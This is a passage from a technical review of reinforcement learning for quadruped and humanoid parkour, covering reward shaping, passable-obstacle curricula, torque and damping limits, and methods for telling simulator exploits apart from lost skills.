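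r = −α₁ · |v_x − v_target| − α₂ · v_y² + α₃ · exp(−|ω_yaw|) − α₄ · Σ (τ · ω)² + 2

Here v_x is the forward speed, v_y the sideways speed and ω_yaw the turning rate, while τ and ω are the torque and speed of each joint. The final 2 is a bonus for staying alive. The reward doesn't prescribe a gait, a foot height or a body angle.

With solid obstacles, this reward can favour giving up. The weight α₁ is 1 and the target speed is about 1 m/s, so a robot that stops in front of a box loses 1 point per step but still collects the bonus of 2. A clumsy attempt to climb uses energy and usually gets the robot no further. Zhuang and colleagues therefore trained each obstacle skill in two stages:

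1. Make the obstacles passable, and spread measurement points through the robot's body, with extra points around the hips and shoulders, which contain the motors.
2. At each step, find which points are inside an obstacle and how deep they are, and deduct a penalty.
3. After each episode, make the obstacle harder if the penalty was small and easier if it was large.
4. When learning levels off, make the obstacles solid, remove the penalty and continue training.

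The penalty is

r_penetrate = −Σ over p of ( α₅ · 1[p] + α₆ · d(p) ) · v_x

where 1[p] is 1 if point p is inside an obstacle and 0 otherwise, and d(p) is its depth. This gives the robot credit for partial success. If it lifts its front half clear of a box, fewer points pass through the box than if it walks straight ahead. With a solid box, both attempts would simply fail.

The factor v_x keeps the robot from reducing its total penalty by sprinting through obstacles. Suppose ten points are inside a block 0.8 m long, each adding a penalty of 0.01 per step, and ignore the depth term. At 50 steps per second, a robot moving at 1 m/s spends 40 steps in the block and receives a total penalty of 4. Without the factor, a robot moving at 2 m/s would receive a total penalty of only 2. With it, the penalty per step doubles and the total stays at 4. A robot that stops inside the block has no penetration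 penalty, but it receives a penalty of 1 per step for missing its target speed, so it gains nothing by stopping.

Difficulty ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. For climbing, this meant boxes from 0.20 to 0.45 m high, so each step added 1.25 cm. The passable stage took 12 hours on one graphics card and the solid stage took 6. The researchers then trained a single policy to imitate all five, using a depth camera instead of exact information about the obstacles.

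They also trained policies with solid obstacles from the start. The table gives success rates in simulation, on a range of obstacles that extended beyond the hardest in training:

| Training | Climb | Leap | Crawl | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid obstacles throughout | 0% | 0% | 93% | 86% |
| Passable obstacles, then solid | 95% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Single camera policy trained to imitate the two-stage policies | 86% | 80% | 100% | 73% |

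Crawling and tilting mainly require a change of posture, which a robot can find through small adjustments. Climbing and leaping require a whole sequence of movements to succeed before they bring any reward. This probably explains why the passable stage mattered much more for them. An extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states did not produce climbing or leaping either.

The comparison may overstate the benefit of passable obstacles. The adaptive curriculum used the penetration penalty to measure progress, so the policies trained only on solid obstacles apparently had to train without the curriculum as well.

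Zhuang and colleagues tested the real A1 ten times at each difficulty. The robot climbed a 0.40 m box in 80% of attempts, leapt a 0.60 m gap in 80%, and crawled under a bar 0.2 m high in 90%. It also squeezed through a slit 0.28 m wide, narrower than its body. When it failed to climb a box, it sometimes pushed itself back for a longer run-up and tried again, although the reward had no term for retrying.

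### Why passing through a box did no lasting harm

Walking through a box is an exploit, but the second stage makes it harmless by making the boxes solid. A policy that still walks into them gets stuck and earns less reward, so training favours movements that work against a solid surface. The passable stage changes the policy that the second stage starts from, but not the final standard for success.

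This argument applies only to the rule that the researchers restored. If the simulated motors had been too strong in both stages, making the boxes solid would not have corrected the motor strength. The stage with solid boxes also has to last long enough for the policy to unlearn any behaviour that depended on passing through them.

The researchers were stricter about the motors. The A1's motors can briefly deliver 33.5 Nm, but on the real robot they capped the torque at 25 Nm, about 75% of that peak. To do so, they kept each target angle a within a range around the joint's current angle θ:

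(Kd · ω − 25) / Kp ≤ a − θ ≤ (Kd · ω + 25) / Kp

With a stiffness gain of 50 and a damping gain of 1, the target angle can be up to 0.5 rad from a stationary joint, or 0.7 rad ahead of a joint turning towards it at 10 rad/s. Because the allowed range moves with the joint, it limits torque without stopping the leg from folding or extending fully. A fixed range around the standing pose would also restrict the leg's movement. Zhuang and colleagues report no climbs at full torque, so it is unknown how much the torque limit reduces climbing height.

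The training used moderate randomisation. Motor strength varied by up to 10% either way, friction from 0.5 to 1.0, and added mass from 1 to 3 kg. The training also simulated camera delays of 0.20 to 0.26 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 20 to 26 cm.

### A free choice of heading, but a rule about edges

Passable obstacles are not necessary for learning to climb and leap. Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots*, trained the A1 on solid obstacles throughout, starting with easy ones and moving each simulated robot to harder terrain as it improved. They relaxed the reward instead:

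r_tracking = min( v · d, v_cmd )

In this formula, v is the robot's velocity, d is a vector of length 1 pointing to the next waypoint, and v_cmd is the commanded speed. With a command of 1 m/s, a robot that leaps towards the waypoint at 2 m/s earns a reward of 1, the same as a robot that walks towards it at 1 m/s. The exponential reward would have penalised the leap.

The waypoints also replaced an operator's heading commands. In a second stage of training, the policy learned to predict the right heading from its camera. A trained operator steering the real robot with a joystick did worse, because jumps and tilted ramps needed sudden corrections that the operator could not make in time.

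More freedom can also let a robot avoid the task. When the researchers went back to rewarding speed relative to the robot's own body, the policy turned and walked around hurdles. It could not get around high steps, and its average progress on them fell from 0.99 to 0.14 of the course. The waypoint reward prevents this because the robot earns less for moving in any direction other than toward the waypoint.

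Cheng and colleagues also added a conservative rule that deducted reward whenever a foot touched down within 5 cm of the edge of a box or gap, because the simulated robot tended to step very close to edges to save energy. Without the penalty, average progress in simulation was slightly better, at 0.99 compared with 0.98. But the robot stepped on edges more than twice as often, and the real A1 sometimes missed the edge and fell.

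With this policy, the A1 climbed a 0.5 m box and leapt a 0.8 m gap. It also ran across tilted ramps and walked on its front legs in a handstand. The handstand required its own style reward, which the operator could switch on and off.

### Climbing with the knees

In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues built on the arrival reward to train the 55 kg ANYmal D. They trained separate policies for walking, jumping, climbing up, climbing down and crouching, and a navigation policy that chose among them. Each skill policy only had to get the robot to the right position and heading by the time limit. The robot was also allowed to touch obstacles with its knees and shanks, which many controllers forbid.

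The researchers still penalised hard impacts on the feet, to protect the motors. This penalty could have taught the robot to stay on top of the box, but because knee contact was allowed, the robot could climb down without hitting the ground hard. It knelt at the edge, lowered its body, landed on its front legs and used its bent knees as hooks to let its hind legs down gently.

Training with relaxed rules also let the robot use most of its physical range. In one run on the real robot, a hip joint turned through more than 160°. In simulation, the policy used a motor's full torque to climb a 0.9 m platform. The training boxes and gaps went up to 1 m, and success in simulation dropped sharply near that size, which the researchers attribute to the robot's physical limits.

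The navigation policy did show caution. When the target was on a box, the robot could climb straight up or take a longer route over lower boxes. It would climb straight down from heights of up to 1 m, but when going up it switched to the longer route at much lower heights. Hoeller and colleagues attribute the difference to disturbances in the navigation policy's training, which affected climbing up more than climbing down. The climbing policy had not changed, so the robot could still have the skill but use it less often because of how the navigation policy was trained.

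### Temporary freedom for a weaker robot

*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) also used Solo-12, which has 3D-printed shells. Solo-12 is about the same size as a Go1, but the Go1 has two to three times as much thrust for its weight. *SoloParkour* used a reward like the one in *Extreme Parkour* and enforced limits with constraints as terminations, the method from the previous section.

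As in the earlier Solo-12 experiments, the rules on collisions and foot forces were strict from the start, and the joint limits tightened during training. The rules on keeping the body level and on how many feet should touch the ground applied only on flat ground and the easiest obstacles.

The strict collision rule kept Solo-12 from climbing with its knees as ANYmal did. The two projects probably treated knee contact differently because Solo-12 was much more fragile.

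The researchers also raised the controller's damping gain from 0.05 to 0.2 while the first policy trained. They had found that low damping made agile skills easier to discover, but policies with higher damping worked better on the robot. At a joint speed of 10 rad/s, these gains produce resisting torques of 0.5 and 2 Nm. With a stiffness gain of 4, the policy has to move the target joint angle 0.125 rad further ahead to cancel the lower torque and 0.5 rad to cancel the higher one. The nearly random actions of early training are less likely to produce the larger offset consistently.

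The real Solo-12 climbed a 0.40 m step in 85% of attempts, leapt a 0.35 m gap in 70%, and always crawled under an obstacle 0.20 m above the ground. When the researchers removed the constraints from the final stage of training, the policy completed more of the simulated terrain but broke the limits far more often. They judged it unsuitable for the real robot, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its extra ability would have worked outside simulation.

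The constraints also omitted the battery's current limit, as did the simulator. The policy respected the motor limits but probably exceeded this one, and the researchers believe this damaged the batteries over the course of the experiments. The ANYmal that ran faster in simulation than in reality had exposed a similar omission.

The table compares the obstacles with the robots' sizes:

| System | What it relaxed | Duration | Climb, relative to robot's height | Gap, relative to robot's length |
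|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Physics: solid obstacles | First stage only | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Reward: fixed heading and exact speed | Permanent | 2 | 2 |
| Hoeller and colleagues | Reward: speed and timing; style: feet-only contact | Permanent | 2 | 1.5 |
| Chane-Sane and colleagues | Physics: damping; reward: joint limits | Early training | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| | Style: level body and foot contacts | Permanent on harder obstacles | | |

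The ANYmal ratios come from Cheng and colleagues' own comparison. The ranking is rough because the teams measured success differently, and ANYmal climbs step by step while the A1 leaps. The two A1 results are the most comparable, and the permanent change to the reward produced bigger jumps than the temporary change to the physics, but the projects also differed in many other ways.

### Measuring agility against dogs

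Obstacle height does not show how quickly a robot can combine its skills. Caluwaerts, Iscen and colleagues (2023), in *Barkour*, adapted dog agility contests into a course that fits in a 5 m square. The robot leaves a table, weaves between poles, climbs over a 30° A-frame, jumps a 0.5 m board and finishes on another table. Its score is

1 − 0.01 · (full seconds over 10.64) − 0.1 · (obstacles failed or skipped)

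The 11.5 kg quadruped averaged 24.6 seconds and a score of 0.77 over 71 runs. Its best featured run took 20.4 seconds and scored 0.91. Two small dogs averaged about 9 seconds and scored 1.00.

The score gives little weight to speed. A robot that clears every obstacle but finishes ten seconds late scores 0.90, the same as one that finishes in time but fails one obstacle. On average, the robot took 2.7 times as long as the dogs, so completion time is a better measure of timidity than the score.

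The robot cleared the weave poles every time but took 9.3 seconds, while the dogs took less than 4. Training doesn't fully explain the slower time, because the robot had no flexible spine and had to turn its wide body sideways to fit between the poles. It cleared the jump in only 38% of attempts, and most failures involved touching the edge of the board.

In a further test, the researchers trained one policy on all the terrains at once, using the same reward as for walking. On the real robot, this policy walked and weaved well but could not climb the A-frame or make the jump. Policies trained specifically for those obstacles had already done both on the same hardware, so the robot was capable of them.

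Randomisation helped agility here. The standard ranges worked at speeds below 1 m/s, but jumps and slope climbs above 2 m/s transferred poorly until the researchers also varied the body's inertia and joint friction and randomised the motor model. The jumping policy learned to run on flat ground first, then to cross gaps, and the additional randomisation was added only in the last stage. Like passable obstacles, this temporarily relaxed the physics, because the policy could learn the jump before it had to work on so many versions of the robot.

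### Parkour in 2025 and 2026

*Acrobotics* trained one policy for a simulated ANYmal to cross eight kinds of terrain. It permanently relaxed the style rules on obstacles by rewarding a trot only on flat ground, but it heavily penalised having all four feet in the air on any terrain. After 20,000 training iterations, the robot galloped over gaps that it had earlier crossed one foot at a time. Some cautious behaviour can therefore disappear with more training, without any change to the settings.

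The robot was still cautious on the highest drops, where it tried to keep its feet on the ground and sometimes tipped over. A policy trained with the *Extreme Parkour* method jumped or fell off instead, and sometimes survived. The researchers warn that such carelessness could be a problem on a real robot. The *Extreme Parkour* policy also failed all 30 attempts at their version of the Barkour course, which their own policy almost always completed. They suspect the method suited the A1's faster joints better than ANYmal's.

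Removing penalties did not make the *Acrobotics* policy more capable. After 5,000 iterations, the full version completed at least 87% of the course tests. A version trained without the penalty for leaving the ground completed 83%, and one trained without the torque penalty completed only 1%. Each figure for a removed penalty appears to come from one training run, so small differences may be due to chance. The researchers have not yet tested these policies on hardware.

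A quadruped can also use its surroundings to do what its motors could not do alone. *PUMA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained the DeepRobotics Lite3 to cross gaps and reach platforms by kicking off sloping walls. The policy received suggested footholds, and the reward was permanently relaxed so that the policy earned it for getting the front feet close to them, even if it did not hit them exactly.

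The researchers compared PUMA with a policy whose main task was to reach the footholds. In simulation, with walls sloping at 80°, that policy placed its feet more accurately at gaps, with an average error of 7.0 cm compared with PUMA's 9.3 cm. But it cleared 88% of the gaps and reached 64% of the platforms, while PUMA managed 96% and 95%. The suggested footholds came from simple rules that did not account for whether the robot could reach them given its motion, so following them strictly could spoil a jump.

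PUMA kept the usual penalties on tilting, joint power and abrupt actions, and its researchers traced weak jumps to the training algorithm instead. Their method used separate networks to predict the future return from the task, the footholds and the penalties. When one network predicted all three, the robot pushed off the wall too weakly, and its success at the gaps with 80° walls dropped from 96% to 46%. An engineer might easily have blamed a torque limit for this weak push-off.

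On the real Lite3, PUMA crossed a 1.2 m gap in all ten attempts at each wall angle. It reached a 0.7 m platform in all ten attempts with a 60° wall and in eight of ten with an 80° wall. Typical failures across PUMA and the variants tested for comparison included missing the wall, tilting the body too little, and touching the wall without pushing off effectively. The paper reports randomised physics and camera delays but gives no randomisation ranges or motor limits.

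Researchers have also extended parkour to humanoids. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) presents a framework for training humanoids that sense the terrain ahead, and *APEX* (2026) trains them to get across high platforms. *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (2026) chains dynamic human skills by motion matching, a computer animation technique that picks recorded clips to suit the current pose and path. Recorded motion may help much as passable obstacles do, by giving the policy a usable vault to start from. The bicycle robot's front flip also began with an example motion, which suggests that strict physical limits can come later.

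### When freedom made a gait unstable

He and colleagues had to make some conditions harsher for their fast Go1. They permanently relaxed the reward by giving the robot a destination instead of a speed to follow. On flat simulated ground, this freedom can produce unstable gaits that exploit the simulator, so they added the rough ground and low blocks described earlier.

The researchers also introduced another disturbance, random torques on the joints, gradually so that the disturbances would not hold back early learning. The torques began at zero and grew by 0.78 Nm with each of nine difficulty levels, reaching about 7 Nm. The physics therefore started out relaxed and became harsher, while the change to the reward stayed in place.

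Other penalties were strict from the start. The robot lost reward for using more than 85% of a motor's torque limit or 90% of its speed limit. For a motor with a 20 Nm limit, the torque penalty starts at 17 Nm, and each newton-metre above that subtracts 20 points per step. The speed reward is at most 10 points per step, so this penalty acts almost like a hard cap.

The reward also deducted 20 points for each step with all four feet off the ground. At its top speed of 3.1 m/s, the robot already earned 6.9 of the 10 possible points for speed, so running faster could add at most 3.1. On those two terms alone, a flight phase that took up more than about 16% of the running time would lose more points than extra speed could add. The penalty was meant to keep the body controllable, but a robot trained with the same weights would have little incentive to learn a running gait with long flight phases.

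He and colleagues also moved some of the caution into a second policy, used for recovery. When a separate network predicted that the fast policy was about to hit something, the recovery policy took over and slowed or turned the robot. The recovery policy's training allowed the knees to touch the ground, which the fast policy's training penalised, so that the robot could brake as hard as possible. The researchers set the switching threshold slightly on the safe side to allow for prediction errors, but not so far that the recovery policy would interrupt ordinary running.

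## How to tell a prevented exploit from a lost skill

When an engineer tightens a simulator setting and the robot becomes slower, the change may have prevented an exploit or made the robot lose a skill. The training logs can look the same in both cases, so the engineer has to test the policies outside the simulators they were trained in.

### Testing each policy under the other's settings

The basic test compares two policies under three sets of conditions:

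1. Train one policy under the strict settings and one under the relaxed settings, keeping everything else the same.
2. Run both policies under the strict settings, the relaxed settings and a reference. The reference is the real robot or, if that is too risky, a simulator with better-measured motors, joints and floor.
3. Score every run by the same physical measure, such as speed or jump height. The return is unsuitable if the strict settings include extra penalties, because the same motion then earns different returns.
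4. If the relaxed policy also wins in the reference, train it further under the strict settings and score it again.

The table shows invented results for three robots, A, B and C. The scores are average speeds in m/s over an obstacle course, with a fall counted as zero.

| Policy (all scores invented) | Strict settings | Relaxed settings | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict policy, all three robots | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
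| Relaxed policy, robot A | 0.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Relaxed policy, robots B and C | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Relaxed policy after further strict training, robot B | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Relaxed policy after further strict training, robot C | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

On robot A, the relaxed policy is faster only under the relaxed settings, so the strict settings prevented an exploit. On robots B and C, the relaxed policy is also faster in the reference, so the strict settings caused a lost skill. The relaxed policy's low score of 0.9 under the strict settings is weak evidence against it, because it had never trained under them.

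The extra training distinguishes B from C. Robot B keeps its fast gait and reaches 2.9 m/s under settings where training from scratch reached only 2.0 m/s. The strict settings allowed the gait but kept the robot from discovering it, and a curriculum that starts with relaxed settings may be enough to fix this. The engineer should also train the strict policy for the same number of extra steps to check whether longer training alone explains the gain.

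Robot C returns to the slow gait, which suggests that the strict settings make the fast gait either impossible or less rewarding. Retraining the robot under the strict physics, with a reward for speed alone, can help show which. If the robot runs, the penalties caused the slow gait.

To check Robot A's result, the engineer should also train a third policy in a simulator set to the best estimate of the real robot. In the earlier example of a glide, a run and a shuffle, the run would never appear if the engineer compared only the loosest and strictest simulators, so the strict settings would seem to have only helped.

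Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniXtreme*, carried out something close to the fourth step on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Using moderate randomisation, they first trained a policy to copy flips, breakdancing and martial arts. They then froze it and trained a small second network to correct its actions under harsher conditions, which included a torque–speed envelope, motor friction, a penalty for hard braking at the knees, and starting poses and speeds that varied up to 50% more. However, they let the robot tilt further from the recorded motion before the episode ended, 1.2 rad instead of 0.8, so that it could learn to recover.

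In simulation, the success rate on the most dynamic motions was 95.2% before the second stage and 95.6% after it. The real G1 completed 91% of 157 attempts at 24 motions, so the harsher settings still allowed these skills. However, the frozen policy and the recorded motions made it hard for the robot to switch to easier movements. The researchers also did not train the same system under the harsh settings from the start, so it is unknown whether those settings would have kept the robot from discovering the skills.

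### A flip that was both an exploit and a skill

In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) carried out much of this comparison for a front flip. Their robot was a one-legged hopper that weighed 12.45 kg and stood 0.89 m tall with its knee straight. They trained one policy with constant torque and speed limits, which form a rectangle on a torque–speed plot, and another with a realistic torque–speed envelope.

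| Policy trained with | Simulator with rectangular limits | Simulator with realistic envelope | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangular limits | Full flip | Landed before completing the flip | Not reported |
| Realistic envelope | Not reported | Full flip | Full flip |

The hopper must move its joints quickly twice during the flip, first when it straightens its knee and pushes off with its ankle, and again when it folds its knee in the air to spin faster. The motors can produce less torque at these speeds. In simulation, with the policy trained with the envelope, the hopper left the ground turning at 7.4 rad/s and reached 10.6 rad/s by folding its knee. The policy trained with rectangular limits commanded more torque than the envelope allows during both movements. Once the simulator enforced the envelope, the hopper turned too slowly under this policy and landed early.

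The first policy's flip was an exploit, but the robot could do a slightly different flip. An engineer who saw only the failed version might have ruled out flips. Kang and colleagues did not train a policy with limits tighter than the robot's real ones, so their results don't show how large a safety margin would still allow the flip.

### Simulation optimisation bias and the optimality gap

Muratore and colleagues defined two quantities that help explain these patterns. One is the simulation optimisation bias, b, introduced earlier: the average amount by which the best score in n sampled worlds exceeds the best score that any policy can earn over the full range. The other, the optimality gap, measures how far a particular policy with weights θ_c falls short of the best one:

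G(θ_c) = max over θ of J(θ) − J(θ_c)

Here J is a policy's average return over the full range, and Ĵₙ is its average return in the n sampled worlds. For the policy θₙ that wins in the sampled worlds, the bias and the average gap add up to the average drop between its training score and its true score:

E[ Ĵₙ(θₙ) − J(θₙ) ] = b + E[ G(θₙ) ]

The same calculation works for the glide, the run and the shuffle if we replace J with the score on the real robot. The best of the three gaits scores 7 by that measure.

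| Simulator | Winning gait | Best simulated score minus best real score | Optimality gap on the robot | Drop from simulation to robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | glide | 10 − 7 = 3 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 10 |
| Tightened | run | 8 − 7 = 1 | 7 − 7 = 0 | 1 |
| Tightened further | shuffle | 4 − 7 = −3 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 0 |

An exploit causes a large drop in performance from simulation to the robot, whereas a lost skill is easy to miss because it causes an optimality gap with little or no drop. The shuffle's bias is negative. The proof by Muratore and colleagues rules out a negative bias only for robots that resemble a draw from the simulated range, and a simulator stricter than the robot breaks that assumption.

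Their training method, SPOTA, estimates the optimality gap without using the robot:

1. Train a candidate policy on a set of sampled worlds.
2. Draw several new sets of worlds, and train a separate comparison policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each comparison policy in the comparison policy's own worlds, with identical starting states and sensor noise, and record the difference in return.
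4. Calculate an upper confidence limit on the average difference. If it is too large, start again with more worlds.

The estimate tends to be too high, because each comparison policy has already trained in the test worlds. Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person who has to set a catapult for the lowest possible shot without knowing whether it stands on Mars or Venus. With 30 sampled worlds, the chosen setting sent the person about 4.2 m higher than the best setting would have, but the estimated gap was about 5.0 m.

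SPOTA can also miss lost skills, which is a more serious limitation for an engineer looking for them. If every sampled world has motors too weak for a jump, none of the comparison policies can jump, and the estimated gap can be zero. If the candidate has an overly cautious gait, comparison policies that start from it may also stay close to that gait.

The study also measured the trade-off between normal and difficult conditions on two laboratory devices, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. It compared SPOTA with EPOpt, a method that trains on the worlds where the policy does worst. In simulation, EPOpt traded some performance under normal conditions for better performance under difficult ones, such as low friction.

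Policies trained only on the nominal simulator solved the task in simulation, but on the real devices they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. The randomised policies succeeded in most cases. Some loss of nominal performance can therefore be worthwhile, and a lower score in the nominal simulator does not prove that the robot has lost a skill it could use.

### Relaxing one setting at a time

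If the basic test shows a lost skill, the engineer still has to find which setting caused the loss. The simplest way is to return one setting to its relaxed value, retrain, and see whether the skill comes back. *Grow Your Limits* did this in simulation for the action range.

Relaxing one setting at a time can fail when two settings each block the skill. Suppose a jump needs a knee torque of 20 Nm and an action range of 0.4 rad, but the strict settings allow only 15 Nm and 0.2 rad. Relaxing either setting alone doesn't restore the jump, so both appear harmless. Starting with both relaxed and tightening one at a time shows that each setting blocks the jump.

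With five settings and five training runs for each condition, testing every combination takes 32 × 5 = 160 runs. Changing one setting at a time from the fully strict and fully relaxed conditions takes 60 runs, including the runs for those two conditions. Muratore and colleagues considered a similar search to explain why their nominal policy failed to balance the real ball. They suspected friction, but warned that training policies at several friction values, then doing the same for the next parameter, could take prohibitively long.

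On the G1, Wang, Zhu and colleagues added the harsher conditions one after another and judged the results on the real robot:

| Skill | First policy only | Motor limits added | Wider randomisation also added | Braking penalty also added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Unstable | Stable | Stable | Stable |
| Breakdancing | Unstable | Unstable | Stable | Stable |
| Acrobatics | Failed | Unstable | Failed, mainly through motor protection | Stable |

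No single change was enough for every skill. Because each change stayed in place when the next was added, the table doesn't show whether the braking penalty would have worked without the wider randomisation.

Another test takes less compute because it changes the simulator without retraining the policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes SimuGuard, a program that records every physics step of a manipulation test, replays the episode exactly, and then reruns it with one simulation parameter changed. If a robot's jump disappears when only the floor's stiffness changes, the jump depends on that stiffness. The rerun cannot show what the policy would have learned if it had trained on the other floor.

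A poorly chosen reward can also keep a robot from learning a skill. When Kang and colleagues rewarded the hopper for the rotation speed of its thigh, it swung the thigh at up to 8.7 rad/s without leaving the ground. When they rewarded angular momentum, it jumped but kept its leg extended and turned too slowly to complete the flip. Loosening the torque limits would have been the wrong fix in both cases.

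### Checking the physics of a recorded motion

Several checks need only a log of the simulated motion. To check the motors, the engineer plots each joint's torque against its speed, over the measured envelope. For example, a torque of 80 Nm at 15 rad/s exceeds the envelope fitted for Spot's knee by 17 Nm. The plot should show both the torque the policy commanded and the torque the simulator applied, because clipping removes any excess from the applied torque.

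Points outside the envelope prove that the robot cannot perform that exact motion, but they do not rule out a similar motion inside it, as the hopper's flip shows. Kang and colleagues found that the successful policy also pushed the knee motor close to the edge of the envelope around take-off, so operating near the limit does not indicate an exploit. The plot is less informative for an over-cautious policy, because a robot that walks around every obstacle may never come near the torque limit that discouraged jumping.

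To check energy, the engineer adds up the mechanical work of the motors. For a jump from rest on a rigid floor, the body cannot gain more energy than the motors supply:

gain in kinetic and potential energy ≤ sum over joints of ∫ τ · ω dt

A 12 kg robot that raises its body 0.2 m during the push and another 0.3 m in the air gains about 59 J of potential energy. If the motors delivered only 45 J, the other 14 J came from a simulation error, such as a foot that sank into the floor and was thrown back out. Even if the energy adds up, the jump may still be an exploit, because a simulated motor can supply the right amount of energy at an impossible torque and speed.

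Overlapping objects can also make a good policy look bad. In one test in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, the robot correctly placed a can in a basket. Within a single physics step, the simulator registered the can as inside the basket wall and threw it out. The error happened between two camera frames, so the video showed the can flying but not the cause. Such failures were frequent across more than ten policies. SimuGuard finds them by flagging any object that starts moving faster than gravity or contact with the robot could cause. If something similar happens in the reference simulator, a real skill can look like an exploit.

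To check friction, the engineer divides the horizontal force on each foot by the vertical force. If this ratio peaks at 0.5 during a turn, the turn is possible on a real floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8 but not in a strict simulator with a coefficient of 0.3, so the robot loses a usable skill. If the ratio peaks at 1.1, the turn is an exploit, because the foot would slip on the real floor too.

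Zhao and colleagues add two checks from their work on humanoids. One is to look for consistent joint-limit violations, because policies that had them in the first simulator reliably failed in the second. The other is to look at the policy's raw output as well as its motion, because high simulated damping can smooth the motion and hide aggressive actions.

### What a second simulator can show

A sim-to-sim test can quickly reveal motions that depend on the details of one simulator. The choice of commands affects how small a difference the test can detect. When Zhao and colleagues tested a G1 policy in MuJoCo for 50 seconds, the error in forward speed was 0.070 m/s with scripted commands and 0.142 m/s with random ones. The random result had a standard deviation of 0.019 m/s across ten runs, which fell to 0.003 m/s when the test was extended to 500 seconds. Scripted commands make it easier to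 compare two policies, but they include fewer sudden changes than random commands.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) ran each policy in MuJoCo for 1,000 seconds, with a new command every ten seconds, and measured the share of the 100 segments completed without a failure. A slow policy can score well on this measure, so an engineer looking for lost skills also needs to record speed. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes a larger test suite that covers different levels of difficulty and combines the results into one robustness score. Such a score could rise if a robot stopped jumping and therefore fell less often. The hardest obstacle the robot can clear on each type of terrain is a better indicator of lost skills.

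Two simulators can also share an error. Both may use the same file with the wrong motor limits, or both may leave out the battery. Suppose an engineer gives a fast gait a 50% chance of working on the real robot, and a simulator passes 90% of gaits that really work and 30% of those that don't. If the gait passes, its chance of working rises to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%

A second simulator with the same accuracy would raise this chance from 75% to 90% if its errors were independent of the first's, but would leave it at 75% if it repeated every mistake. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) proposes a similar way to estimate the probability of real success from simulated success. A second simulator is therefore most useful when it differs from the first in the part suspected of being wrong. For example, switching to a different contact solver is a weak test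 of a gait that depends on motor torque.

A reference simulator built from measurements is reliable only near the conditions the engineer measured. To check their joint model, Bjelonic and colleagues subtracted the simulated joint angles and speeds from the real ones and plotted the differences, which should cluster around zero. But they recorded the real motion with the legs in the air and moving at no more than 2 Hz, so the check did not cover foot contact or anything as fast as the push-off in a 0.30 m jump.

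The danger is clearer in simulators learned from recordings, which can be wrong about conditions far from their data. The ones that *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* rebuilt were accurate on recordings they had not trained on, yet useless for training policies. The failed policies had moved into conditions 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the original researchers' policy had. Even when given the robot's true recent motion, these simulators predicted at most 12% of falls 0.2 seconds ahead. *Beyond Domain Randomization* reports a similar case, in which a learned model predicted stable walking for a policy that failed catastrophically in the physics simulator the model was meant to imitate. An engineer should check whether a reference simulator's data included jumps or similar motions before trusting its prediction about a jump.

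Successful training does not prove that a simulation is accurate either. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) compared several ways of setting the physics of simulated furniture and other jointed objects. Policies learned to close a cabinet with 100% success under every method, but the researchers caution that this does not mean that all the simulated cabinets were realistic.

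### Does the simulator rank policies correctly?

To choose between a strict and a relaxed policy, the engineer mainly needs the reference simulator to put them in the right order. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a measure of this, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient:

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

Here xᵢ is policy i's score in simulation, yᵢ is its score on the robot, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A simulator in which every policy moves at half its real speed still gets a perfect 1. The measure therefore does not favour a shuffling gait merely because it is equally slow in simulation and on the robot.

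Recent manipulation studies report high values. *H2RBench* (2026) compared four methods on four tasks and found correlations of 0.97 when training used only robot data and 0.89 when it also used as many human demonstrations as possible. *LocoManiLab* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods for controlling a humanoid on three tasks. The methods' average success rates were 77%, 53% and 50% in simulation and 70%, 53% and 47%, respectively, on the robot.

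On the cup-carrying task, two methods ranked in opposite orders in simulation and on the real robot. One succeeded in 16 of 20 simulated attempts and 6 of 10 real ones, the other in 17 of 20 and 5 of 10. A single different result in either setting would have produced a tie there, so the reversal could easily be chance. The researchers also trained separate policies for simulation and the robot, so the experiment compares training methods and does not test the same policy in both settings.

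These policies learned from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning is more likely to exploit the simulator's errors, which may make the ranking less reliable. To compare strict and relaxed settings, the engineer should calculate the correlation over policies trained under both, because a set of cautious policies may be ranked correctly without testing the parts of the simulator that matter for fast motion.

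### Proving that a motion is possible

Trajectory optimisation can show whether a motion is possible without the need to train a policy. It searches for joint angles, torques and contact forces that carry the robot from start to finish while obeying the equations of motion and every limit. Nguyen, Bao and Nguyen (2024) planned jumps for the Unitree A1 this way in *Mastering Agile Jumping Skills from Simple Practices with Iterative Learning Control*. They divided each jump into a push with all four legs, a push with the rear legs and a flight phase. When they later adjusted the jump on the robot, they also kept each motor within the battery's 21.5 V, using the same kind of voltage limit as for Hound.

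If the optimiser finds a jump under the measured limits, a policy that never jumps has probably lost a skill. If the optimiser also finds a jump under the strict settings, those settings allow it, and the cause lies in the reward or in the search for a good policy. If the optimiser finds no jump, that proves little, because these problems have many local solutions and the optimiser can stop at a poor one.

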